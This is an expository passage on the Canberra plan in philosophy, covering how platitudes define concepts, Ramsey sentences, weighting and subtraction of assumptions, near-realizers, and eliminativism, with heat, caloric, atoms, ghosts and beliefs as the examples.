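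There may also be no theory to recover. Stich and Weinberg describe a rival view from psychology, on which people store detailed examples of a category and compare each new case with them. Recent experiences can bring some examples to mind more easily than others, so the same person may classify the same case differently on two occasions. A set of stored examples is neither true nor false and has no logical consequences, so there is nothing to Ramsify. Jackson's letters suggest an answer, since he distinguished the pattern that people recognize in cases from the brain machinery that lets them recognize it. Stored examples could produce such a pattern too, but if a person's verdicts change with recent experience, there is no single pattern to write down.

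### Whose platitudes count

An auditor also has to choose whose beliefs or verdicts to collect. Nolan expects the choice to depend on the concept. For "gene" or "entropy" we may want the experts' beliefs, and for "heat" or "artefact" those of a wider community. Different groups may also use the same expression differently. North Americans say someone "lucked out" when they were lucky, while British and Australian speakers say it when someone ran out of luck, so a list that combined both groups' platitudes would describe something very strange.

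A list can also record just one person's concept, which may be enough if that person only wants to check their own goals. Jackson, however, argued that philosophers who want to address other people's concerns about free will or morality had better mean what other people mean by those terms. He agreed that this sometimes requires opinion polls, but thought philosophers often know that their own verdicts are typical. His example of fieldwork was presenting Gettier cases to a class of students.

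Stich and Weinberg objected to these classroom polls because students at elite universities don't represent the public, and those who choose philosophy are even less representative. They added that the teacher has strong views about the right answer, and a show of hands discourages dissent. With Shaun Nichols, they gave people the story of Bob and Jill on a written questionnaire. Among participants of European background, 74% answered that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. But 57% of those of East Asian background and 61% of those of Indian or Pakistani background answered that he really knows. Later researchers who repeated the survey did not find this difference, so the figures are weak evidence about culture, but the criticism of classroom polls doesn't depend on them.

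Jackson responded to this kind of disagreement by saying that the groups have different concepts, unless somebody is confused. This protects the method, but the auditor then has to say whose concept is being examined, and a verdict on one group's concept may not apply to another's.

Raatikainen also worries that even if a community as a whole has enough platitudes, most of its members may not know all of them, because knowledge of a subject is often spread among many people. The philosopher compiling the list could easily be missing some too.

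### Tigers, laws and whales

The philosophers Mark Johnston and Sarah-Jane Leslie object that many platitudes are generics, sentences such as "tigers have stripes" that describe a kind without specifying how many of its members fit. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, so having stripes isn't a necessary condition for being one. If an auditor rewrites the platitude as "every tiger has stripes", a single stripeless tiger makes the Ramsey sentence false, and the auditor concludes that there are no tigers. Replacing "every" with "most" doesn't work in general. People accept that ducks lay eggs, although only adult females do, but they reject the claim that ducks are female, although every duck that lays eggs is female.

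The auditor can instead leave the generic as it is. The Ramsey sentence is then true if there is a kind of animal whose members have stripes, eat meat and so on, and the actual species fits this description even if a few tigers lack stripes. Lewis required only that an O-term be understood before the list is drawn up, and generics meet that requirement. Nolan adds that on a generous conception no single platitude is much like a necessary condition. With the generic left in, though, we can no longer tell from the list alone whether a particular animal is a tiger. We also have to investigate the kind that fits the list and see what its members have in common, such as their ancestry.

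Sometimes the list has too few platitudes that connect the concept to the rest of the world. Jackson called the platitudes that lead into a network of concepts from outside "input clauses", and those that lead out of it "output clauses". For pain, tissue damage is an input and wincing is an output, and we can recognize both without knowing what pain is. Law has few platitudes like these. Most people agree that legislatures make law, that courts apply it and that it imposes duties, but "legislature", "court" and "duty" are partly legal words themselves. If we Ramsify them along with "law", little is left to connect the role to anything outside law.

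We might still say that law is a system of rules from recognized sources, that an organization interprets and applies them, that they are meant to regulate social life in general and take priority over competing rules, and that nobody can opt out of them. A powerful church with its own courts could fit this description about as well as a state does, so the list doesn't settle whether the church's rules are law, which is the sort of question people wanted help with. The list is still useful because it excludes the rules of chess, which govern only a game that nobody has to play. Nolan counts an analysis as a partial success if it identifies the general sort of thing we are looking for. Asking lawyers for more platitudes would lengthen the list, but it might also bring in their disputed theories of what law is.

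Externalists about meaning doubt that competent users of a word need to share any platitudes. On their view, what a word applies to depends partly on the speakers' surroundings, the word's history and the experts to whom speakers defer. Someone who thinks whales are fish can still talk about whales. Sharing platitudes also doesn't guarantee that people are talking about the same thing. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants could accept all our everyday platitudes about "water" and still be talking about XYZ.

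One reply is to add platitudes about the word itself, such as that water is the stuff our use of "water" comes from, or that whales are what experts mean by "whale". Nolan also offers a reply that doesn't require platitudes to give a word its meaning. Suppose we believe that being a whale is the only property whose bearers swim in the ocean, all bear live young, in some cases eat plankton, and so on. Biologists then discover that only animals with a certain kind of DNA have a property fitting this description. We can infer that to be a whale is to have that kind of DNA. The inference works if the platitudes are true, whether or not they have anything to do with what "whale" means.

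This answer works well when something fits the platitudes, but it helps an auditor less when nothing does. If the platitudes about ghosts are false, an externalist can say that ghosts are real and people have always been wrong about them, just as some were wrong about whales. "Ghost" might then apply to the creaking stairs that led people to use the word. To conclude that there are no ghosts, we have to assume that at least some of the platitudes determine what the word can apply to.

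### How the list changes the verdict

Before Einstein, almost everyone assumed that if two events happen at the same time for one observer, they happen at the same time for all observers. Relativity implies this is false for observers moving relative to one another. A strict list for "at the same time" would leave the claim out, because a child who has never thought about moving observers still understands the phrase, so the audit would miss the false assumption. But if an engineer programmed two fast-moving space probes to transmit "at the same time", without specifying for which observer, the instruction would rely on that assumption.

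A generous list of platitudes about simultaneity would include the claim, which would reveal the assumption. But no relation between events fits that list exactly, so unless the auditor accepts a near fit, the auditor must conclude that no two events ever happen at the same time. That conclusion is absurd if two clocks on the same wall have just struck noon.

A generous list can also include commitments that most users of the concept never had. Jackson thought it was part of everyday morality that enough critical reflection would resolve moral disagreements. Stich and Weinberg replied that they doubted reflection could do this, and that many of their undergraduates called themselves moral relativists. If Jackson's claim goes on the list for "right" and some disagreements survive any amount of reflection, the audit may lead to the conclusion that nothing is right or wrong. The undergraduates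 could reasonably object that they never assumed reflection would resolve moral disagreements, and that this was an audit of Jackson's concept instead of theirs.

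## Deciding which platitudes define the concept

Suppose an auditor in 1800 collects five platitudes about heat: it flows from hot bodies to cold ones, it makes bodies expand, it comes from burning, it feels warm, and it is a weightless fluid whose total amount never changes. We can count the first four as true, with a few exceptions, but the fifth is false. If all five define "heat", nothing fits the postulate, so heat doesn't exist. If only the first four define it, heat exists and people were wrong about its nature.

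Hardly anyone today would say that heat turned out not to exist. To conclude from the list that heat exists, the auditor also has to know how much each claim matters to the concept.

### Quine's worry

One way to sort the list would be to separate the claims that are true because of what "heat" means from those that depend on what the world is like. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that nobody had managed to draw this distinction.

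Quine mostly accepted truths of logic such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". We can turn "No bachelor is married" into that sentence by replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but we may do so only if the two expressions mean the same. Quine asked what makes them mean the same. A dictionary can't, because its editor only reports how people already use the words.

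We can test whether two expressions mean the same by checking whether swapping them ever turns a true sentence into a false one, but only if we already know which sentences are true by meaning. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, so in many sentences we can swap them safely although they differ in meaning. To tell them apart, we need sentences such as "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", and we can't understand "necessarily" here without that knowledge.

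Quine allowed one clear exception, when somebody deliberately introduces a new expression as an abbreviation for an old one. Nobody introduced "heat" in this way, so the exception doesn't help us decide which of the five platitudes define the concept.

Papineau explains how this worry seems to lead to holism about meaning. If some words get their meaning from a theory, and we can't separate the claims that define a word from those that don't, then every claim in the theory contributes equally to the word's meaning. This would be a serious problem for an auditor, because if someone falsely believed that heat cures colds, nothing would fit that person's concept of heat.

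Most philosophers want to avoid this conclusion. Jerry Fodor denied that theories give words their meaning at all, and Michael Devitt looked for a sharp line between defining claims and the rest. Papineau finds neither reply plausible. He accepts that the line is blurred and argues that this often does no harm.

### Lewis's clusters

If the postulate joins all the platitudes with "and", a single false platitude makes the whole postulate false. Lewis's detective might say that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, and then the story as told would be true of nobody. For the platitudes about the mind, Lewis therefore preferred "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them", which is true as long as most of the platitudes are true together.

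Take the five platitudes about heat, and let "most" mean at least three. We write down every group of three claims, join the claims within each group with "and", and join the groups with "or". The number of groups is

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

We don't need to add the groups of four or five claims, because anything that fits one of those also fits a group of three. Something fits the cluster if it fits at least one of the ten groups. Heat fits the four groups that leave out the fluid claim, so it fits the cluster even though that claim is false.

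Clusters soon become too long to write out. If there are twenty platitudes and "most" means at least eleven, there are 167,960 groups of eleven. We can state the same condition as "at least eleven of these twenty claims are true of it".

A cluster also avoids part of Quine's worry, because it doesn't require any single platitude to be true by meaning. For Lewis, the only claim true by meaning is that either most of our platitudes about pains and beliefs are true or pains and beliefs don't exist.

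A weaker condition has the disadvantage of letting in more candidates. Flames come from burning, feel warm and make nearby bodies expand, so they fit one of the ten groups. Heat and flames then both fit the cluster, and by Lewis's rule for ties "heat" names nothing. Heat fits four of the claims and flames only three, but a disjunction is simply true or false of each candidate, so to use that difference we have to count how many claims each one fits.

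Lewis also described how to make a platitude mandatory. We take it out of the cluster and add it with "and", so that nothing can fit the postulate without fitting that platitude. His example was that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are in pain. He did not say whether this claim should be mandatory, but he worked out what would follow if it were. Suppose somebody were in the state that usually counts as believing oneself to be in pain, but not in the state that usually counts as pain. Because either all the mental terms name something or none do, that person would have no beliefs, pains or other mental states.

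### Weighing the claims

Papineau objects that Lewis's cluster treats every platitude as equally important. It also requires us to count platitudes, and the count depends on how we word them. We could split the fluid claim into three: heat is a fluid, the fluid has no weight, and the total amount of the fluid never changes. All three are false if there is no fluid. Heat then fits four claims out of seven instead of four out of five, so its share falls from 80% to 57%. If something must fit at least 60% of the claims to count as heat, splitting that one claim changes the conclusion from "heat exists" to "heat does not exist".

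Papineau suggests ranking the claims by importance and giving each candidate a score, to which the more important claims contribute more. To see how this works, let the four true claims about heat weigh 1 each, let the fluid claim weigh w, and require a candidate to earn at least 60% of the total weight. Heat passes if

4 / (4 + w) ≥ 0.6

which means that w can be at most 2⅔. If the fluid claim weighs 2, heat scores 67% and survives. If it weighs 3, heat scores 57% and there is no such thing. At this pass mark, any claim that carries more than 40% of the total weight has a veto, like the protected platitude about pain.

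By the same arithmetic, two words can share a list of platitudes even though only one of them refers to something real. Suppose a chemist accepts the same five claims about "heat" and "caloric", the old name for the supposed heat fluid. The claim that it is a fluid weighs 1 for "heat" and 4 for "caloric", and the other claims weigh 1 each. The real phenomenon then scores 80% on the first set of weights and 50% on the second, so heat exists and caloric does not. While everyone believed in the fluid, the chemist could have used the words interchangeably in all five claims. If we join the platitudes with "and" and Ramsify, we get the same Ramsey sentence for both words, which leaves out the difference between them.

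Papineau doesn't think the pass mark has to be exact. Suppose any mark from 55% to 75% would be reasonable. Heat passes and caloric fails at every mark in that range, so neither verdict depends on the choice. A word whose fluid claim weighed 2 would score 67%, which would pass at some reasonable marks and fail at others, so the audit would have no definite result.

It is harder to say where the weights come from. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* mentions several things that come in degrees, including how certain people are of a claim, how widely they share it and how much they take it for granted. Nolan calls the choice of weights "a vexed question". He has the impression that Canberra planners weigh platitudes, but he is less confident about what explains their judgments.

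In an audit, a claim's weight should reflect what people would say about the concept if the claim turned out to be false, rather than how certain they are of it. People can be certain of a claim and still keep the concept if they have to give the claim up. If certainty determined weight, the diamond machine's programmers would have given great weight to the claim that atoms are fundamental, and the discovery of nuclear physics would mean that there had never been any diamonds.

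### Papineau's three groups

Papineau begins with a model simpler than a score. It divides the accepted claims about a subject into those that certainly help define the term, those that certainly don't, and those that perhaps do. He thinks we can find out by experiment whether a community uses a word this way. We could ask our chemist of 1800 what would follow if there were no fluid but everything else on the list were true. The answer "Then there is no heat" would show that the fluid claim certainly helps define "heat". "Then we were wrong about heat" would show that it certainly doesn't, and "I'm not sure" would show that it perhaps does.

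Asking people whether they would keep using a word if a claim proved false gives evidence, but not proof, of whether the claim defines the concept. They might keep the word after a defining claim fails because they have decided to change its meaning, although Papineau thinks we should want some sign of that decision, such as an announcement. People can also misjudge what they would say, as physicists might have if asked about the old definition of momentum.

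The term names the same thing whichever in-between claims we count as defining it, provided that exactly one thing fits the claims that certainly define it and that this thing also fits all the in-between claims. Adding claims can't bring in new candidates, and these claims don't exclude the one we have.

Papineau's example is "atom". Suppose the definition clearly includes the claims that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind of atom, and that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. It may be unclear whether the definition also includes having a nucleus. In practice this doesn't matter, because the things that fit the first three claims do have nuclei. It would matter only for an imaginary world in which similar particles had no nuclei, and Papineau thinks scientists can leave that question unanswered.

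The vagueness does matter when an in-between claim is false. People used to assume that a straight line is the shortest path between two points and that straight lines obey Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees. Physicists then discovered that physical space is not exactly Euclidean. If the first assumption is definitely part of the definition of "straight line" and the second is a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether physical space has no straight lines or has some that don't obey Euclid. The same would be true of "heat" if the chemist of 1800 answered "I'm not sure" about the fluid claim.

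Vagueness about which claims define a concept can also matter when the undisputed claims are too weak to single anything out. For example, several kinds of DNA sequence fit the undisputed claims about genes, so biologists need further criteria to say which of them are genes.

In such cases Papineau recommends making the definition more precise, but he doubts that any fact makes one way of doing so right. Scientists once thought that both electricity and caloric were fluids flowing between bodies. They were wrong both times, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that scientists kept the old word when they wanted to appear to continue their predecessors' work, and denied that the thing had ever existed when they wanted to distance themselves from that work.

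If Papineau is right, some questions about what a concept assumes have no answer until somebody chooses one. His model is also less reassuring before a discovery than after it. The claim that atoms have nuclei is harmless because we know it is true. But an auditor usually examines a concept because nobody yet knows which of its assumptions are false, so any in-between claim could turn out to be false, as Euclid's geometry did. The auditor can at least list these claims and note that if one is false, that would leave open whether the concept survives.

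### Ramsey's difference test

We also need to know what each claim requires of the world, since a claim that requires nothing can't cause a concept to fail. Ramsey (1929), in *Theories*, explained the meaning of a theoretical sentence by comparing two Ramsey sentences. We take everything the theory already contains and Ramsify it, then add the new sentence and Ramsify again. If T is the existing theory and P the added claim, we compare

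∃x T(x, o)   with   ∃x (T(x, o) and P(x, o))

The meaning of P is the difference between the truth conditions of these two sentences. Ramsey proposed this as an account of meaning, but using it to find out what a concept assumes about the world is this report's own reconstruction.

What a claim adds depends on the rest of the theory. In one of Ramsey's examples, a person moves among three coloured places and can see a place's colour only by standing there with open eyes. The claim that the third place is blue at a certain moment normally rules out seeing red there then. But if the theory already implies that the person is somewhere else or has their eyes shut, the claim adds nothing, unless another law connects the colour of that place to other things the person might see. Similarly, Ramsey held that the question of whether the back of the moon is made of green cheese is meaningful if our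 theory of the moon allows that we might find out.

We can apply the test to the claim that every ghost is a dead person's spirit. In the basic ghost theory, the Ramsey sentence requires only that something in the house makes a noise. First suppose that "spirit" is an O-term, so that everyone already understands what a spirit would be. Adding the claim gives a Ramsey sentence equivalent to

*Something in the house makes a noise and is a dead person's spirit.*

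A creaking stair makes the old sentence true but can't make the new one true, so the test has identified a serious commitment.

Now suppose that "spirit" is as much in need of explanation as "ghost". It is a T-term, and we have to replace it with a variable too. Because a spirit is the spirit *of* somebody, this variable stands for a relation. The new Ramsey sentence is

*There are a property and a relation such that something has the property, and everything that has it makes a noise, is in the house and stands in the relation to a dead person.*

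This is very easy to satisfy. The property can be being the creaking stair, and the relation can be one that the stair bears to Napoleon, such as existing after he was born. The sentence requires only that something in the house makes a noise and that somebody has died. Everyone already knows that people have died, so that fact belongs in the theory we started with, and the difference disappears.

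The claim about spirits seems harmless only because we removed the word that gave it content. To restore the content, we need platitudes that connect spirits to things we already understand, for example that a person's spirit keeps their memories after the body has decayed. A stair has no memories, so it would no longer fit the description. An auditor who finds no difference should therefore check how many of the important words have become variables before concluding that a claim assumes nothing.

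The test also doesn't show whether the added claim is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, adding a claim and adding its negation may each give us a true Ramsey sentence. If a stair creaks upstairs and a tap drips downstairs, we can add "every ghost is upstairs" and let "ghost" apply to the stair, or add "some ghost is not upstairs" and let "ghost" apply to the tap.

We can use the test in reverse on heat by dropping one platitude at a time. If "fluid" is an O-term, the Ramsey sentence of all five claims is false, and it becomes true only when we drop the fluid claim. This works because the list contains only one mistake. If two platitudes express the same false assumption in different words, dropping either one alone leaves the sentence false, so the test identifies neither. To be safe, the auditor would have to try every subset of the claims. Five platitudes have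 32 subsets, but twenty have 1,048,576.

We can find the claim that makes the Ramsey sentence false and still not know whether the concept can do without it. The test gives the same result for "heat" and "caloric", because in both cases the Ramsey sentence becomes true when we drop the claim that the thing is a fluid.

### Subtracting an assumption

Deleting a platitude always leaves the other platitudes, even when they no longer describe anything like the original concept. The philosopher Stephen Yablo has developed a more demanding operation, logical subtraction, which sometimes leaves nothing. In *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence* (2012), he asked what physics implies about the physical world if numbers do not exist. For example, an astronomer might give a formula by which the number of new stars halves every millennium. Subtracting the assumption that numbers exist leaves the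 claim that each millennium produces twice as many new stars as the next.

Yablo writes A − B for what remains of a claim A when we take away B, something A implies. If B is true, the remainder has the same truth value as A. If B is false, we look for a fact that is compatible with B and would guarantee A if B were true, but doesn't guarantee A by itself. We also look for a comparable fact that would guarantee that A is false. If we find only the first kind of fact, the remainder is true. If we find only the second, it is false. If we find both or neither, it has no truth value.

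Two triangles are congruent if they have the same shape and size. If we subtract "they are the same size" from "they are congruent", we get "they have the same shape". We can compare the shapes of two triangles equally well whether or not their sizes match, so the subtraction works perfectly. Subtracting "the tomato is red" from "the tomato is scarlet" fails, because scarlet is not red plus a separate ingredient that a green tomato might also have.

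Subtracting one claim from another can leave a remainder that is true or false in only some cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The usual answer is that I try to raise it. Yablo rejects this because I might try and fail just as a gust of wind lifts my arm, and then I would not have raised it. If a man is dead, the remainder is false, since he wouldn't have raised his arm even if it had gone up. If he is alive but tries and fails, the remainder most likely has no truth value.

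In an audit of concepts, Yablo's rule separates "diamond" from "ghost". The claim that a stone consists of fundamental carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, assumes that atoms are fundamental. If we subtract that assumption, the remainder depends on how the atoms are bonded, which we can check whether or not atoms have parts. The claim that there is a ghost on the stairs assumes that spirits survive death. If we subtract that assumption, the remainder is false when the house has no stairs. But if there are stairs and no spirits, no fact about the stairs would guarantee a ghost even if spirits did survive elsewhere. The remainder is therefore never true in a world without spirits, so "ghost" lacks the kind of descriptive core that "diamond" has.

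A related problem in conversation is distinguishing what speakers take for granted from what they assert. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* gives a test for this. If a friend says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", you can reply "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru". It would be odd to reply "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport", because that is what your friend was telling you. An auditor can use such replies to find assumptions that speakers wouldn't think to list as claims.

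A false presupposition is harmless, in Yablo's sense, if the speaker still says something we can judge true or false. Suppose someone says that the man with the martini is a philosopher, but the man is drinking water. We can still check whether he is a philosopher. Similarly, a cook in 1800 who believed heat was a fluid could truly say that the heat of the pan melted the butter.

To find what such a speaker has claimed, Yablo asks what we would have to add to the presupposition to reach the original sentence. He rejects the simpler method of asking whether the sentence would be true if the presupposition were true. Imagine that an empty chair is the lost throne of France, so that if France had a king, he would be sitting in it. People still call "The King of France is sitting in this chair" false, because it implies that somebody is in the chair, and the chair is empty. For the same reason,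 an auditor can't defend a claim about ghosts by arguing that it would be true if ghosts existed.

Philosophers disagree about how far subtraction can be trusted. *Conversational Exculpature* calls the idea "notoriously nebulous" and reports that earlier attempts to define it were unsuccessful or inconclusive, and that Yablo's later work has not entirely resolved the difficulties. *The Limits of Subtraction* (2017), a reply to Yablo, argues that in some cases subtraction leaves nothing interesting. That would be a serious problem for someone who needs a remainder, as Yablo does for numbers, but an auditor can treat it as evidence that a concept has no core.

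Even after a clean subtraction, the auditor still doesn't know whether the old word applies to what is left. The result is the same for "heat" and "caloric", as it is with the difference test. Only the platitudes' weights, or a decision about how to use the words, can distinguish the two.

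## Finding what fits the role, and when the concept fails

Once the auditor has a role, they search the best available theory of the world for something that fits it. *Why the Canberra plan won't help you do serious metaphysics* (Majeed, 2017) uses the stock example of pain. In this example, which simplifies the neuroscience, scientists discover that the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, fills the pain role. The facts about C-fibres therefore settle the facts about pain.

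The result is only as good as the theory the auditor searches. An auditor who searched the chemistry of 1800 would have found a fluid that fitted all five platitudes about heat and concluded that the concept was sound. The audit could have shown in advance that "heat" depended, or might depend, on the fluid, but only experiments could show that there was no fluid.

### Near-realizers and the four verdicts

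Often nothing fits the role exactly. In that case, Lewis allowed the term to name a *near-realizer*, which fits most of the role or its most important parts. Canberra planners call the nearest one the "best deserver" of the name. The term names it only if it fits the role closely enough and nothing else fits equally well.

In 1995 Lewis used this idea to defend the existence of qualia, the felt qualities of experiences, such as the way a headache feels. As Majeed explains, Lewis granted that our everyday concept includes "revelation", the idea that just having an experience shows us its essential nature. If qualia are states of the brain, revelation is false, because having a headache doesn't teach us about neurons. But brain states could still do the other things we expect of qualia, such as letting us tell experiences apart, and Lewis thought this was enough for them to deserve the name.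 He admitted that there is no settled answer to how closely something must fit a concept to deserve its name.

The search can end in four ways. If exactly one thing fits the whole role, we *keep* the concept as it is. For example, physicists in the 1930s introduced the word "neutrino" for an undetected particle that would carry away the energy missing from some radioactive decays, and in 1956 they detected it. If we find only a near-realizer, we *revise* the concept by giving up the claims that are false of it. If several candidates fit about equally well, the concept *splits*, and we have to choose one of them or give each its own word. If nothing comes near enough, the concept is empty and *collapses*. Philosophers who draw this last conclusion about something are called eliminativists about it.

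### Six historical cases

| Term | Claim that failed | What people found instead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | It is a weightless fluid | Energy, largely in the motion of particles | Revised |
| Caloric | It is a weightless fluid | The same energy | Empty |
| Phlogiston | Burning materials release it | Burning materials take up oxygen | Empty |
| Witch | Witches have magic powers | People without magic powers | Empty |
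| Atom | Atoms cannot be divided or destroyed | Particles with parts, which still combine into compounds | Revised |
| Gene | A single kind of thing fits the role | Several kinds of DNA sequence | Split |

According to Jackson, "atom" survived and "phlogiston" did not because of how much of the role each theory got right. Early atomic theorists made some serious mistakes, but enough of what they believed is true of the particles we now call atoms. Phlogiston theorists were wrong about most of the role, including the direction in which the substance moved.

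Papineau suggests that it may have been unclear beforehand whether magic powers were part of the definition of "witch", just as it was unclear whether straight lines had to obey Euclid. This is harder to believe of witches than of straight lines, because courts convicted people of witchcraft for supposedly using magic.

These cases don't support the idea that concepts carrying more theory are more likely to collapse, so they give an auditor no reason to estimate the danger by counting theoretical commitments. "Atom" was a highly theoretical word for things nobody could see, yet it survived the loss of two central claims, while the loss of one claim left the everyday word "witch" with nothing to refer to. Papineau likewise found no obvious principle to explain why "electricity" survived and "caloric" did not.

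But that comparison may be unfair. People in the eighteenth century also talked about the "electric fluid", and that expression disappeared much as "caloric" did. "Heat" and "electricity" may both have survived because people also used them for things they could feel or see, such as warmth and sparks. If so, a word's survival depends less on how much theory comes with it than on whether it has a use outside the theory. A few famous cases can't establish this, and Papineau and Majeed chose their examples to make points about reference. Neither tried to score a large sample of concepts for theoretical load and check which ones collapsed.

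### Majeed's argument from the history of science

If a term could refer only to something that fits its role perfectly, scientists who replace a false theory but keep its terms would be changing the subject without noticing. Allowing terms to refer to near-realizers, which fit the role imperfectly, prevents this only if the two theories have enough of the role in common. Majeed argues that near-realizers can't explain why some terms survived.

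Majeed doubts that successive theories of the atom do. John Dalton's atoms had no parts. J. J. Thomson described a positively charged body with electrons inside it, and Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr replaced that body with a nucleus, which the electrons orbited in empty space. Later physicists concluded that the particles in the nucleus consist of quarks. Yet physicists took all these theories to be about atoms.

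Majeed's other main example is autism. Psychiatrists used to classify it as a form of childhood schizophrenia, which they blamed on cold, "refrigerator" mothers. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual began to define autism by behaviour, such as unresponsiveness to other people and resistance to change. Psychiatrists presumably didn't think they had started treating a different condition. But if the old and new roles have too little in common, the Canberra planner must be an eliminativist about atoms and autism, and hold that the words as originally used referred to nothing.

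The atom example is not very convincing. Majeed acknowledges that the theories share some claims, for example that atoms are very small bits of matter that react to form compounds. If these claims matter most, as they do in Papineau's definition of "atom", the same particles are the best deserver throughout. A planner could defend autism in a similar way, because psychiatrists before and after 1980 associated the word with some of the same behaviour. Majeed replies that the earlier psychiatrists saw this behaviour only as a symptom of autism, not as autism itself. But a psychiatrist in 1970 who learned that mothers were not to blame might well have answered, "Then we were wrong about the cause." By Papineau's test, that answer would be evidence that the cause was not part of the definition.

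Hindsight also makes near-realizers too easy to defend. Once scientists have kept "atom" and dropped "phlogiston", anyone can choose weights that produce those verdicts. An auditor needs weights that reflect what people would have said before the outcome was known.

### Concepts with a fallback

One way to record what people would say is to make it part of the concept. In 2003 the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell analysed "qualia" with two conditionals. If there are nonphysical states of the kind dualists describe, "qualia" refers to them. If there are none, but physical states fill the relevant role, it refers to those physical states.

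"Heat" can be defined in the same way. If a weightless fluid flows from hot bodies to cold ones, "heat" refers to that fluid, and otherwise it refers to whatever makes bodies expand and feel warm. "Caloric" has only the first half of this definition, so it refers to nothing if there is no such fluid.

The second candidate for a conditional concept fits its own clause exactly, so we don't have to ask whether it is near enough. Many concepts need only one clause. Majeed's example is "music player", which applies to gramophones and mobile phones because both play music.

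Majeed accepts that conditional concepts arguably solve the problem of changing the subject. The definition of "atom" could have one clause for Dalton's theory, another for Rutherford's and so on. Dalton's contemporaries need not have heard of Rutherford's theory, as long as they would have used "atom" in Rutherford's way if told the theory was true. Majeed objects that the conditionals don't tell us which theory is true, and so can't settle what the world is like. This matters less to an auditor, who can ask scientists. A bigger problem is that the list of clauses has no obvious end, and people can't reliably predict what they would say about a theory nobody has invented yet.

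### Whether there are beliefs

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey), Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that connectionist models of the mind could show that nobody believes anything. These models represent the mind as a network of simple connected units, much like an artificial neural network. As Papineau explains, the models give reason to think that no mental state has the internal causal structure that people commonly attribute to beliefs. For example, we normally think that a person's belief that the shop is shut can stop them from going there, while their other beliefs play no part. In a network, the same connections may store many pieces of information at once, so it can be impossible to say which piece caused an action. If the definition of "belief" includes the usual causal structure, and no state has it, there are no beliefs.

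Mallon, Machery and colleagues break the eliminativist argument into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is a theory of reference on which "belief" names whatever best fits our everyday description, or nothing if nothing comes close. The second is that, according to science, nothing comes close. The conclusion is that beliefs don't exist. Mallon and colleagues credit William Lycan with pointing out that the argument needs the theory of reference. If "belief" gets its reference in some other way, beliefs could exist even if our everyday psychology is false.

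Stich later changed his mind, arguing in 1991 that there is no fact of the matter about whether connectionism implies that there are no beliefs. His reasons were that our intuitions about language don't settle what "belief" refers to, and that the kind of reference they pick out is not especially important anyway. Papineau accepts the first reason but finds no support for the second. He doesn't think the connectionists are right about the mind. But if they were, and if it is unclear whether causal structure is part of the definition of "belief", it would be indeterminate whether beliefs exist. An audit can therefore end without any of the four verdicts, at least until somebody makes the word more precise.

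### Replacing a concept

When a concept applies to nothing, we can adopt a similar one that does apply to something. Jackson recommended this after concluding that our concept of personal identity is empty. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* describes two other approaches. Many philosophers look for personal identity among things we already accept, such as a continuous series of bodily or mental states. Others posit something new, such as a soul that stays the same while the rest of the person changes.

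Jackson could have counted continuity of body and mind as a near-realizer of personal identity instead of replacing the concept. The two policies might lead people to say the same things in future, but they differ on whether what people said in the past was true. Suppose Anna borrowed money in March and said that she would repay it in June. If continuity was always near enough, she could have been right that the same person would repay the loan. On Jackson's view she was wrong, although we can now use the replacement concept to say something similar and true.

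Whether we revise or replace a concept also matters to someone auditing a goal. If we revise it, we can claim to be pursuing the same goal with a better understanding of it, but replacing it gives us a new goal, and somebody has to decide whether to adopt that goal.

### The causal theory of reference

Canberra planners assume that a word names whatever fits a description. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that words for natural kinds, such as "tiger" and "water", don't work this way. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, set out the rival causal theory. Someone first applies the word to samples, such as animals they can see. Other people borrow its reference by learning the word from them, and pass it on. The word "tiger" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the original animals, even if speakers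 are badly wrong about them. Kripke imagined discovering that an optical illusion had misled everyone and that tigers have three legs and no stripes. He held that "tiger" would still name those animals.

According to Hansen (2015, *Experimental Philosophy of Language*), Kripke argued that something could belong to a natural kind without having any of the properties people associate with it. Lewis's clusters and Papineau's weights don't answer this objection. If Kripke is right, an auditor can't show that a natural-kind concept is empty just by showing that nothing fits the platitudes, and would have to trace the word back to its first samples.

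Papineau objects that on the causal theory, too many words refer to something. "Phlogiston" would refer to air that has lost its oxygen, and "spirit possession" to psychological disturbance, but we normally say that neither phlogiston nor spirit possession exists. He adds that physicists introduced words such as "neutrino" and "quark" before any experiment gave them something to point to, so they had to rely on a description.

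A causal theorist can reasonably reply that these words work by description and "tiger" doesn't. But then we have to know which kind of word we are dealing with before we audit a concept.

### What people say about the catoblepas

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) tested how people use a word when its description is false but its use traces back to a real thing. In *Ambiguous Reference*, they argue that the same word can refer by description in one conversation and by causal history in another. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a legendary creature with scales on its back, a head like a bull's and a gaze that kills. Participants read that, according to researchers, the legend grew out of encounters with wildebeests.

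In the first of four experiments Hansen describes, participants said whether catoblepas are more like rabbits, which exist, or like goblins, which don't. Those who had first read a neutral story about the dinosaur triceratops tended to answer that catoblepas don't exist. Participants who had instead read that early scientists held many false beliefs about triceratops, for example that it was a bison, were significantly less inclined to give that answer. An example of scientists correcting their mistakes apparently made people readier to think that earlier writers had been wrong about a real animal.

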